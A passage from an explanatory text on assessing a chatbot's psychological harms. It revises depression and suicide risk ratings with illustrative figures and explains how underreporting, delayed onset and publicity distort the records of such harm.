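Chance could have produced a difference of this size from a true effect anywhere between about 5 and 25 in 1,000, but even the lower figure is five times the old estimate. The file changes like this:

| Scenario | Old estimate | Old risk | New estimate | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression of up to six months (level 2) | 7 in 10,000 | Medium | 105 in 10,000 | Serious |
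| Longer depression (level 3) | 3 in 10,000 | High | 45 in 10,000 | Serious |
| Suicide (level 4) | 1 in 200,000 | Medium | Under review | At least medium until the review ends |
| Whole product | | High | | Serious |

The 30% is still the old assumption, since a six-month study can't measure how many illnesses last longer than six months. Even at the lower figure of about 5 in 1,000, the longer depressions would affect about 15 users in 10,000. That is enough to count as a serious risk, so the company doesn't need to wait for better data before acting.

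The study was too small to measure suicides. If the old estimate for the fatal scenario was too low by the same factor of 15, the probability would be about 1 in 13,000 and the risk would be high. The company should investigate that possibility separately, because a chatbot can make many people mildly ill without increasing suicides by the same factor.

The company caps sessions and switches off the memory feature while it looks for the cause. It also informs the authorities, because EU product-safety law requires a manufacturer to do so immediately when it has reason to believe its product is dangerous. It schedules the next review for six months later, when it will know how many of the 70 users have recovered. It keeps the old rating on file, with its date and reasons, so a later assessor can see which estimate was wrong.

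Lowering a rating should require evidence of the same quality. Six months without complaints would not be enough, because users who become depressed rarely complain to the company.

### The harms that nobody reports

A harm reaches the record only if somebody notices it, connects it to the product and tells the company or an authority. With a broken leg, all of this usually happens the same day. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the users whom a chatbot makes depressed recognise that they are ill, that 1 in 5 of those suspect the chatbot, and that 1 in 10 of those report it:

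1/2 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/100

If a chatbot makes 100 people depressed and 1% of those cases are reported, the record contains one case. If a taxi fleet breaks ten people's bones and 90% of those injuries are reported, the record contains nine. Someone comparing the two records would conclude that the taxis hurt nine times as many people as the chatbot, when the chatbot actually hurt ten times as many as the taxis.

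Multiplying the single report by 100 gives the right answer here only because the reporting rate is known, and the company usually doesn't know it. Even with a known rate, one report is compatible with anything from about 3 to 560 cases.

When a product is gaining users, a delay before harm appears also makes the rate of harm look lower than it is. Suppose an illness takes six months to appear, and the number of users doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 in that time. If 50 people then fall ill, dividing by the current number of users gives a rate of 1 in 2,000. But those 50 people were among the original 50,000 users, so the actual rate is 1 in 1,000.

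Mandatory reporting can make the imbalance worse. The American crash order produces steady data about collisions, but no comparable rule does so for depression. Assessors who rely on official records will then give psychological harm a low probability, so companies will monitor it less and detect even fewer cases.

Reports can also overstate harm. After news stories about chatbots and suicide, more families will look through a relative's conversations, and some will blame the chatbot for an illness that had other causes. A rise in reports may reflect publicity more than an increase in harm. Collecting more reports doesn't solve either problem by itself.

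The company can get better evidence by sending a short questionnaire to a random sample of users every few months, including people who have stopped using the app, and following up with those who don't reply. It then knows how many people it asked, which it can't learn from complaints. It still needs a comparison group to estimate how many of the illnesses the chatbot caused. Until it has one, it should record "no reliable data" for delayed psychological harm in the file, rather than "no reported cases".
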